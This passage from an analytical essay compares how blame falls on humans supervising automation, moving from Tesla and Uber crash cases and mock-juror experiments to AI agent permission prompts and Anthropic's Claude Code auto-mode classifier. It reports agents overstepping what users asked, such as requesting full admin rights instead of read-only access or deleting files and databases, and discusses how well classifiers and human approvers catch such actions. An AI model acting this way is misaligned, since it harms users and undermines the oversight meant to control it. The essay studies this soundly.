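- A camera to check that the driver was paying attention.
- Automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that its marketing misled drivers. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that even the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*.

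Tesla blamed McGee. Its lawyers said the verdict "defies common sense" and that carmakers should not have to pay for reckless drivers, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*. The Chamber of Commerce adds that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that the plaintiffs could not name any car from 2019 that would have prevented the crash.

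Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that on 9 July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to overturn the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That would reduce them to roughly $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending, and the court does not seem to have ruled since.

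Tesla told the plaintiffs that important crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek. A supervising driver who wants to share the blame with a manufacturer usually needs records that the manufacturer holds.

### Later Tesla cases

Tesla has since settled at least two similar lawsuits before a jury could decide them. In June 2026 it settled one over a pedestrian who died in Arizona in 2023 in a crash involving Full Self-Driving, its more advanced driver-assistance system (Chen, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026). The crash had also led to a federal defect investigation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026).

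The other settlement, in September, concerned a Model S that drove into a parked fire truck in California in 2023. The car was travelling at about 70 mph on Autopilot. The driver died and his brother, a passenger, was seriously injured, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), a Chinese news report. The same report says that in 2025 the judge called the name "Autopilot" misleading and let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation go ahead. The settlement spared Tesla a trial over Musk's marketing claims, according to Lambert's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (2026). Its terms are confidential. Settlements like these may compensate families well, but they leave no public finding on how much Tesla was at fault.

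Drivers can still face criminal charges. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. Newsday described the case as probably the first felony prosecution of someone using a partly automated driving system.

### Why the two cases ended differently

Arizona blamed the human driver, and the Florida jury also put most of the fault on the driver but held Tesla partly responsible. The difference had a lot to do with the kind of case. Criminal prosecutors decide separately whether to charge each suspect, and once Polk had ruled out charges against Uber, only Vasquez was left. The Florida jurors had to divide the fault for a single crash, so they could find that McGee had behaved recklessly and still assign some of the fault to Tesla. If Herzberg's family had taken Uber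 to trial instead of settling, a jury might well have put much of the fault on the company.

Uber also had more control over Vasquez's situation than Tesla had over McGee's. Uber developed and deployed the system, chose her route and hours, removed her colleague from the car and had a camera pointed at her. Tesla sold McGee a car, and he decided when to use Autopilot and when to reach for his phone. On these facts, the argument for blaming the company is stronger in the Tempe crash than in the Key Largo crash, but only the Key Largo crash led to a court finding against a company.

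### The argument that a warned driver is at fault

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare today's AI industry to the car industry that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised in 1965 for treating crashes as isolated cases of human recklessness. They argue that we should generally assume operators act in good faith and make the best judgments they can with the information they have. That assumption fits the crew of Flight 447 better than it fits Vasquez or McGee, who both had a clear view of the road and looked away from it.

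The manufacturers' reply is partly right. Anyone who drives knows that looking for a phone at 62 mph is dangerous, and according to the Chamber of Commerce, Tesla gave extensive warnings about what Autopilot could not do. The driver's own actions can also matter more than the automation. In 2026 a Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver said the car was on Autopilot, and the victim's family sued both him and Tesla, according to *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026). The NTSB then found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. If so, it will be much harder to show that Autopilot caused the crash.

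But a driver's fault does not rule out the manufacturer's. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla has no legal basis because the jury held McGee primarily responsible. That does not follow, because the jury's percentages describe how much each party contributed to the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved. The foundation and the Chamber also argue that Tesla's conduct does not meet Florida's standard for such damages. This is a better argument, and the appeals court will have to consider it.

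Warnings also do little to prevent inattention. A driver can understand a warning and still stop watching after months without a problem. The Chamber of Commerce itself, arguing that manufacturers should not have to warn people about obvious dangers, cites a news article on why warning labels may be pointless. If labels do so little, Tesla's warnings are poor evidence that it had done enough to keep drivers watching. The marketing the plaintiffs point to weakens the warnings further, because a driver who hears that a car nearly drives itself has a reason to discount them.

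This supports the verdict more for some of the three missing features than for others. The support is weakest for automatic braking, because McGee was reportedly pressing the accelerator and most people would not expect their car to override them. The Chamber also points out that automatic braking can cause crashes by reacting to hazards that are not there. Uber gave a similar reason for its one-second delay, but after removing the delay it reported no increase in false alarms at test speeds of up to 25 mph.

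Driver monitoring is a stronger example. Florida law judges a product by what was known and feasible when it was made, and the Chamber says that camera monitoring was not customary in 2019. But after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB asked six manufacturers of Level 2 cars to find better ways of detecting inattentive drivers and alerting them. By December 2018, Uber was using cameras to do this, though only in a small test fleet and not in mass-market cars. Tesla almost certainly knew about the problem. It is less clear that an alert would have come in time for McGee, who may have looked away for only a few seconds.

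Geofencing avoids that difficulty because it would have kept Autopilot off before McGee dropped the phone. Whether that would have saved Benavides Leon depends on whether McGee would still have reached for it. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, says he reached for the phone because he believed Autopilot would prevent a crash. In that case, he might have left it on the floor if he had known he was driving the car himself.

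## Experiments on how people divide blame between humans and machines

The Arizona prosecutor and the Florida jury each dealt with a single crash, and the two crashes differed in too many ways to show whether people are generally too hard on the human. Psychologists can test this by giving different readers versions of the same accident that differ in one detail. If Elish is right, readers should blame a human more than a machine for the same mistake, and still blame the human when he or she had little chance of preventing the harm.

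### When the driver and the car both fail

The best-known experiments are in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* by Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020). Participants read stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. Most of the cars have two drivers, one who drives and one who monitors and is supposed to step in after an error. Either can be a human or a machine. Tesla's Autopilot is roughly the case where a machine drives and a human monitors. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was on a 100-point scale, and in the first three studies they also rated how far each driver had caused the death.

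In some stories only the monitoring driver made a mistake, by swerving off a safe course and into the pedestrian. Readers then blamed that driver. In the first study the mistake added 64 points to a driver's rating, and whether the driver was human or machine made no reliable difference.

Participants blamed the human more than the machine when both drivers failed, meaning that the main driver stayed on a deadly course and the monitoring driver did not intervene.

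| Study | Participants | Type of story | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 online workers | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 online workers | Dilemma in which either one or five pedestrians die | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 online workers | Mock news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 people representative of the US | Mock news article | 2.6 |

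People blamed the human more every time, but the size of the gap varied. Studies 4 and 5 used the same materials, yet the gap shrank from about 11 points out of 100 to 2.6 when the readers resembled the American population. Awad and Levine point out that 82% of the demographic subgroups in the last study blamed the human more, but that figure doesn't measure how much more. They also warn that juries may be too lenient with carmakers, which could be true, but a gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence for it.

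A better reason to worry is that the machine's rating fell when a human was monitoring it, even though the machine had done exactly the same thing. In the first study, a machine that drove badly got 68 points when another machine was monitoring it and 57 when a human was. In the second, a fully automated car got 76 points, and a car with a human monitor got 60. This is close to Elish's image of an operator who protects the technology. Some of the reduction is reasonable, since the human in these stories could have saved the pedestrian. Awad and Levine did not repeat the comparison with the national sample, so the reduction may also be smaller among Americans in general.

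The researchers are unsure why people judge this way. Older research suggests that people prefer to explain harm by someone's voluntary act rather than a physical cause, and they may see driving software as closer to a physical cause. If so, the effect could fade as people get used to machines that act on their own.

### Drivers with little chance to react

Blaming a human more than a machine is not necessarily unfair. Elish's claim is about people with little control. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested that part of it on 250 people in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. In the story they used, a car drives itself well for a long time, then reaches a situation it cannot handle and signals the driver to take over at once. The driver fails to, and the car crashes. In one version, the driver was watching the road throughout. In the others,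 the driver was looking for a podcast, reading the news, or just thinking about dinner or a holiday.

Readers understood that a distracted driver was less able to prevent the crash, but this had no detectable effect on how responsible they held the driver. In the statistical model, responsibility ratings on a 100-point scale were about 65 points lower for the car than for the driver, and about 56 points lower for the manufacturer. Drivers whose minds had wandered were held no less responsible than drivers who had chosen to read the news.

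Beckers and colleagues think responsibility should not exceed a person's ability to take control, so they regard these ratings as a mismatch. That standard is too simple for the driver reading the news, who couldn't react because they had chosen to read. It works better for the driver whose mind wandered, because people can't stay attentive indefinitely, even when they try. The ratings of the attentive driver are the strongest evidence for a moral crumple zone. Distraction added only about 10 points to the driver's rating, so readers still held a driver who had done everything right until the handover far more responsible than the company that built the car.

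### Studies that found more blame for the machine

Peng Liu of Tianjin University and his co-author Du found the opposite. When a partly automated car crashed, people were more likely to blame the automation and its manufacturer than the driver, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*.

The findings most likely conflict because the stories differ in who makes the mistake. Awad and Levine found that people blamed the machine less only when both drivers made mistakes. If the automation causes the crash in a story, readers have an obvious reason to blame it and its maker, and little reason to blame a driver who did nothing wrong.

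*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared automated cars with human drivers and found that readers blamed the automated cars more, however difficult the situation was. The human and the machine were not sharing a car, so the result shows that people expect a lot of automated cars but provides very little evidence about who takes the blame when a human was supposed to be supervising one.

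People don't always blame a machine more than a human when each acts alone. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) describes three studies in which 628 people read stories about driving, medicine and the military. In each story, a human and a machine acted independently, with neither supervising the other. Readers blamed whichever had broken a norm, regardless of which was human. In the third study, more blame for one meant less for the other. So people probably have no general bias against humans. The extra blame on humans seems to arise when a human and a machine share one job and both get it wrong, which describes most cases in which someone approves a bad action.

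### Doctors who agree or disagree with an AI

In some ways, a radiologist who reads a scan with an AI's help resembles an approver more than a driver does, because the radiologist can see the AI's finding and has time to think about it. Several teams have studied such cases with mock jurors, ordinary people who read about a lawsuit and decide it as a jury would.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which jurors judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. One group read nothing about AI. The others learned that the radiologist had used an AI and whether it had found the abnormality, and some also learned how often the AI was wrong. Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the abnormality. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors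 and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company that sells radiology AI, reports that there were 1,334 jurors and that 72.9% judged against the radiologist when the AI had found the abnormality. Jurors were more lenient when the AI had missed it too, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reported that jurors judged the radiologist less harshly when they were told the AI's error rates. This makes sense, because a doctor who overrules a machine that often raises false alarms looks less careless than one who overrules a machine that seems infallible.

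The same group then changed how the radiologist worked. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a patient with a suspected stroke. The radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient received a drug that made the bleeding worse. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reported that jurors sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice, with the AI's help, rather than once. Jurors apparently gave the doctor credit for taking care, even though the second reading had not helped the patient.

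Treatment decisions show a similar pattern. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who harms a patient after accepting or rejecting an AI's advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the American experiments as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice.

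This is only partly good news for approvers, who by definition went along with the machine. When a radiologist and an AI both miss a tumour, the AI's failure is some evidence that the tumour was hard to see. But an agent that asks permission to delete a folder is proposing an action of its own, not giving a second opinion on the approver's work, and the approver is the only check on it. The medical results also give a doctor who knows how juries think a reason to follow the AI even when it seems to be wrong.

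### How responsible overseers feel

People who supervise a machine may judge themselves differently from how outsiders judge them. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos of an autonomous delivery drone that got into trouble on each of ten flights. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left some participants with all six and others with four, two or one. On the last flight, the drone crashed whatever they did. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were on a seven-point scale.

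Participants who had only one action available, and so no choice, felt less responsible than those who could choose between two, four or six. They also felt that they had known less and had contributed less to the crash. Whether participants had two, four or six actions made no significant difference. Their ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups.

The group with one action also made the best decisions, but only because the AI in this experiment always left the right action available, except on the last flight, when there was no right action. People with two or four actions were not significantly more accurate than people with six.

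An approval prompt resembles the version with one action, since the approver can only accept or refuse what the agent proposes. Approvers may therefore feel less responsible than if they had chosen the action themselves. The comparison is inexact because refusing a prompt usually prevents the harm, whereas rejecting everything could not save the drone, and participants did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues also didn't ask outsiders to rate the same crashes, so we don't know whether observers would have judged the participants as leniently as the participants judged themselves.

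### From cars and clinics to AI agents

There seems to be no published experiment in which participants judged someone who approved an AI agent's action in response to an approval prompt. Extending the findings about drivers and doctors to approvers is therefore an inference, although a few recent experiments have tested fairly similar situations.

The closest study is *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), a conference abstract that reports two experiments with 780 people. A hospital's AI wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. In one version a nurse has to authorise each of the AI's decisions, in another the nurse only monitors and steps in when necessary, and in a third the AI runs on its own. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible for authorising and for monitoring, and much less responsible when the AI ran alone. If the same is true of AI agents, a user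 who only monitors an agent will be held about as responsible as one who approves each action.

The second experiment also varied how well the hospital had designed the system. In a good design, the AI responded to the considerations that the people in charge would find decisive, and at least one person understood what it could and could not do. When the design was bad, readers held the IT staff and the hospital's board more responsible, but they did not hold the nurse less responsible. This supports Elish, because a badly designed system would have been harder for the nurse to supervise.

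*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026) reports contrary evidence. The experimenters gave 300 people a story about a legal decision that turned out to be wrong. On a seven-point scale, a human who had weighed the evidence independently was rated 5.56 for responsibility. A human who could revise or reject the AI's recommendation was rated 4.44, and one who mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming it was rated 3.87. The AI's rating rose from 1.99 to 4.76. Readers made an allowance for the human's smaller part in the decision. However, the three stories differed in several ways, including what the AI did and how much authority the human had. The experimenters' records also do not show why they left out 18 potential participants.

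These results may be compatible with the car studies. In the legal story, the reviewer's job had become smaller. The driver in the study by Beckers and colleagues still had the whole job of taking over but could not do it in time. People may more readily forgive someone who had a small role than someone who failed in a role that was too hard. That would be bad for approvers whose employer describes clicking "approve" as a full review.

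Experiments about AI agents suggest that blame depends a lot on who chose the harmful method. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), readers judged a case in which an AI makes money for a user by hacking bank accounts. When the user had asked only for money, readers gave the AI 74 points out of 100 for blame and the user 50. When the user had told it to hack the accounts, the AI got 47 and the user 87. An approver falls somewhere in between, because the agent chose the method and the approver agreed to it. Someone who reads a clear request to hack a bank and clicks yes is probably close to the user who ordered the hacking. Davidov, whose prompt mentioned only temporary files, is closer to the user who asked only for money.

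Carro and Lagnado also found that readers rated the user as less of a cause when the story included the developer, but their rating of the AI did not fall. So the human's share of the blame in any of these experiments may depend on whom the story mentions, and the same could easily be true of news reports.

A court cannot find an AI at fault, so any blame people would put on it has to go somewhere else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for a harm between the victim, the user, the AI and the company that developed and deployed it. They then told the jurors that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Just over a third of the jurors had given the AI some of the fault in at least one case, for a total of 97 judgments. In 71 of these, the jurors then moved part of the AI's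 share to the user, the victim or both, rather than all of it to the company.

The 73% figure overstates the shift. Suppose a juror first assigns 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the juror then drops the AI and scales up the other shares proportionally, the user's share rises to 41%, even though the juror still blames the user and the company in the same ratio. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues found a shift towards the user or the victim in 27% of judgments. The shift was towards the user in 16 of 95 judgments, or about one in six.

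In one of their cases, a restaurant owner asks an agent to speed up a slow website, and the agent deletes a neighbour's business records without asking for approval. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first". The case materials also stated that the company could easily have made the agent ask for consent. An approval prompt would have removed both reasons for blaming someone other than the user. The restaurant owner's share of the fault would probably have gone up if he had clicked yes, even without knowing whose files they were. Researchers could test this by adding a sentence to the story in which he approves the deletion.

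Such a test would still differ from how juries and the public judge real accidents. Readers in these experiments spend a few minutes on a short text that states exactly what happened. Real jurors hear weeks of conflicting evidence and have to agree with one another, and the public often learns about an accident from a headline. The jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment all had university degrees, and the gap that Awad and Levine found shrank to a quarter of its size when they asked a representative sample. An average rating also can't establish how much blame a person deserves, because most readers could agree on an unfair judgment.

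## How much control an approval prompt gives the approver

Control is easier to measure than blame, because researchers can show people dangerous actions and count how many they refuse. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They add that overseers must be able to step in and recognise when they should. An approval prompt lets people refuse an action, but it is much less clear how often they recognise what they should refuse.

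### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with "auto mode". In this mode, an AI classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic published its evidence for the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

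For its main experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was being evaluated. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage.

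Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the fall, but testers who approve without reading also get through prompts faster, so they may be overrepresented among those who reached 50. Even 17% is very low for commands that were meant to be clearly dangerous.

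### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six commands that the classifier allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command is stopped whenever the tester refuses it or the classifier blocks it, the two together stop 943 of the 1,053 commands. The classifier alone stops 89.0%, and adding the tester raises that to 89.6%.

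Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or 5%, when a catch rate of 13.6% would have stopped about 16. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too. A second check adds less protection than its own catch rate suggests when it tends to miss the same cases as the first.

The approver's control also depends on whether the user can override the classifier. After a block, Claude Code usually looks for a safer alternative, but it sometimes asks the user for approval. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If the classifier only referred suspicious commands to people who answered as the testers did, the two together would stop only 137 of the 1,053 commands, or 13%, slightly fewer than the testers stopped alone. People would probably be more careful if they knew the classifier had blocked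 the command, but the experiment didn't test this. For some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, Anthropic doesn't let the user's approval override the block. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

Auto mode also has a handover, in which Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user then has to start reviewing actions just when the agent has repeatedly tried things the classifier considered dangerous.

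### How far to trust the result

Anthropic reported these results in an announcement justifying a change to its own product. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands. A catch rate also does not account for false alarms, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Excessive blocking does not seem to explain this result, though. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

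The more serious problem is that the testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than someone whose own website or photographs were at risk. They also knew less about what the agent was supposed to do, which probably matters more than it seems.

In that earlier account, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Users have an advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant by their requests, while it has to infer this. The experiment took away much of this advantage by giving testers an artificial project,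 so people working on their own projects might catch more than six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

Other features of the experiment made the task easier than real approval. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and real commands are not always clearly dangerous. In one incident inside Anthropic, an employee asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped it, but an approver would have had to know what that role allowed to see the problem.

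So 13.6% is a reasonable estimate of how often people catch dangerous commands when they click through prompts in someone else's project, but it is a poor estimate for an engineer carefully reviewing a change to a live database. Anthropic seems to accept this, because it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice would make little sense if careful review caught only one dangerous command in seven.

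### What users do with real prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the earlier account. Anthropic thinks many of them click through by reflex, which may well be true, but the approval rate alone does not show it. If only one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect approver who objects to nothing else will approve 99.9%. The controlled experiment is better evidence of inattention, because every tester saw a command they should have refused.

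Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, as Grigorev's were when he lost his database. For these users, a catch rate measured on prompts overstates how much they oversee, because most actions run without a prompt.

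Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, some manually approved and some run in auto mode. The sample consisted of sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. In the sample, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for.

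This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who follow Anthropic's advice will review high-stakes work by hand, where mistakes can do more harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flags auto-mode sessions more readily, a larger share of them will be harmless, and the percentage will be lower even if auto mode prevents no harm. The comparison does show that some serious, unrequested harm happens in sessions where a person was approving actions.

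### Measuring a person's contribution

A catch rate covers only dangerous actions. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, devised a measure of causal responsibility, which is a person's actual contribution to outcomes. This contribution can be much smaller than the person's official duties suggest. Douer and Meyer cite the idea of moral crumple zones and warn that holding such a person responsible can expose them to unjustified liability.

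The measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about something, in bits. If an outcome Z can take several values z, each with probability p(z), its entropy is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. In the model, Z is the action that actually takes place. Y is the automated system's side of the process: what it measured, how it analysed this and which action it selected. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who already knows Y. The person's causal responsibility is the ratio

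Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

A score of 1 means the system's side does not affect the outcome. A score of 0 means the system's side completely determines the outcome, which would be the same without the person.

Suppose an agent goes through a large collection of files, proposes deleting half of them and leaves the rest alone. Z is whether a given file ends up deleted or kept. If the approver agrees to every proposal, half the files disappear, so H(Z) is 1 bit. But anyone who knows what the agent proposed also knows what happened to each file, so H(Z|Y) is 0. The approver's score is 0 divided by 1, which is 0. (The agent's proposals have to vary. If it proposed deleting every file and the approver always agreed, both entropies would be 0 and the ratio would be undefined.)

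The score rises if the approver sometimes refuses for reasons nobody could predict from the agent's side. The table applies two refusal rates from Claude Code to the same invented files: 3% for permission prompts and 39% for plans, which Claude Code can present for approval before it starts work.

| Proposals refused | H(Z), in bits | Uncertainty left once the proposals are known, in bits | Approver's score |
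|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 3% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 39% | 0.89 | 0.48 | 54% |

A high score does not mean good oversight. An approver who tossed a coin over each proposal would score 62% without protecting anything in particular. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports a milder version of this from a laboratory experiment in which 60 students sorted rectangles into "intact" and "defective" items with help from an automated aid. Students who were bad at the task but had a good aid should have relied on it almost completely, which would have given them a score of 12%. They scored 46%, and would have done better at the task by following the aid. The measure is therefore most useful at the low end, where a score of zero shows that a person changed nothing.

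The measure also assumes that the person and the system behave consistently over time. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers' catch rate fell as they saw more prompts, so one would need separate scores for the start and the end of a session.

### Judging a single decision

A score based on many decisions cannot show how much a person contributed to one accident. Douer and Meyer (2023) proposed two further measures for this in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. One is the person's share of the information behind the decision, and the other is how reasonable the decision was given that information.

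In their example, the chance that something is wrong is 72% judging by the alarm alone, 1% judging by the person's own observation alone, and 8% when the two are combined correctly. Because 8% is much closer to 1% than to 72%, the person's share of the information is 79%. The person ignores the alarm, and something does turn out to be wrong. The decision still gets the top score for reasonableness, because ignoring the alarm had the better expected result given an 8% chance of trouble.

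At the other extreme, an approver who knows only what is in the prompt has a zero share of the information, yet agreeing may be entirely reasonable. Davidov was roughly in this position when he read a request to delete temporary Office files. But the calculation takes the available information as given, so it does not show whether an approver should have looked for more.

### How people judge their own contribution

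People seem to have a fairly good sense of how much they contribute. In the experiment with rectangles and a follow-up with 30 more students, Douer and Meyer compared the students' ratings of their own contribution with their measured scores. Across six combinations of student ability and automated aid, the average ratings and scores were closely correlated (0.94, where 1 is perfect). The students could therefore tell which conditions left more to them, but the correlation doesn't show that they could have given an accurate percentage. Their ratings depended mainly on how good the aid seemed and less on what they had contributed.

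If the same is true of approvers, those who think highly of an agent will feel that they contribute little to what it does. They will often be right, at least if they approve nearly everything. Participants in Faas and colleagues' study also felt less responsible when the AI left them only one action to choose.

Outsiders may give less weight to the quality of the machine when they judge a person's responsibility. In *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) put 60 students in pairs, and one did the sorting while the other watched. On a seven-point scale, the students doing the task rated their own responsibility at 4.5 with a poor aid and 2.5 with a good one. The observers' ratings fell less, from 4.2 to 3.1. This is only modest support for Elish, because observers did not rate the other person as more responsible overall.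 But they did give the higher rating when the aid was good and the person had little to add, which is where she would predict a gap.

At a cheese factory in Israel, a control-room operator presses a button to start cleaning a milk tank when a sensor indicates that the tank is empty. About once a month, one of the factory's 30 sensors is wrong and the detergent ruins the milk. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) calculated in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* that the signal is right 99.975% of the time. Ruined milk costs about 5,000 shekels on average, while leaving the control room to check a tank that turns out to be empty costs 750 in lost production. The cheapest policy is therefore to obey every signal, even a doubtful one, and an operator who does so has a causal responsibility of zero.

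The researchers then described to five employees an operator who had obeyed a false signal during a busy shift and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk, and asked how responsible the operator was. The employee who did the same job said the operator was hardly responsible at all. The shift supervisor said the operator was fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers. Five people are too few to generalise from, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal.

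The managers also had a point. In the story, the shift supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and the real supervisor objected that the operator could have asked. The calculation compares obeying the signal with making a 15-minute trip to the tank, but omits asking a colleague a quick question. The operator contributed nothing under the better of those two policies, but asking may have been better than both. Someone answering an approval prompt may also be able to ask the agent what a command does before approving it.

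### What a record of approval shows

A person can have almost no effect on an agent's actions and still leave a complete record of having approved them. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 100,000 prompts are dangerous. If approvers catch 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, they stop about 14 dangerous actions and let 86 go ahead. The log shows that a person approved each of the 86, and someone may later use that record against the approver. Testers who had already seen 50 prompts caught 5%, and at that rate 95 would go ahead. If the classifier decided alone and caught 89%, 11 would go ahead, and none would be logged as approved by a person.

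A reader could learn very little about safety from the approvals in such a log. If users approve 97% of all prompts, the log will contain about 97,000 approvals, 86 of them for dangerous actions. That is about 0.9 dangerous actions per 1,000 approved, only slightly below the rate of 1 per 1,000 among all proposed actions.

### Why approving a plan can mean more

Approval sometimes gives people more control than this. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Timing and content probably explain much of the difference. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so users can compare it with what they want. Dozens of permission prompts can arrive during the work, and each may show only a single command whose effect depends on details the user can't see.

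Users who reject about four plans in ten are clearly reading many of them, so their approval of a plan is better evidence that they wanted what it describes than a click on the fiftieth permission prompt would be. But people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the rejection rate does not measure how often they spot a dangerous step. Anthropic did not report that figure.

Approving a plan gives control over the agent's goal and general method, but much less over mistakes in carrying them out. Davidov could have read and approved a sensible plan to reorganise his wife's files and still lost the photographs, because the agent was wrong about which folder was empty.

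## How an approval is used against the person who gave it

A log of approvals can decide a dispute even if the approvals prevented very little harm. For example, OpenAI's payment service for agents, ChatGPT Wallet, has the user add a card once and then review the items, the total and the card before each purchase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). The user approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what they allowed the agent to buy. The card network then issues a payment token to stand in for the real card number, and the purchase goes through.

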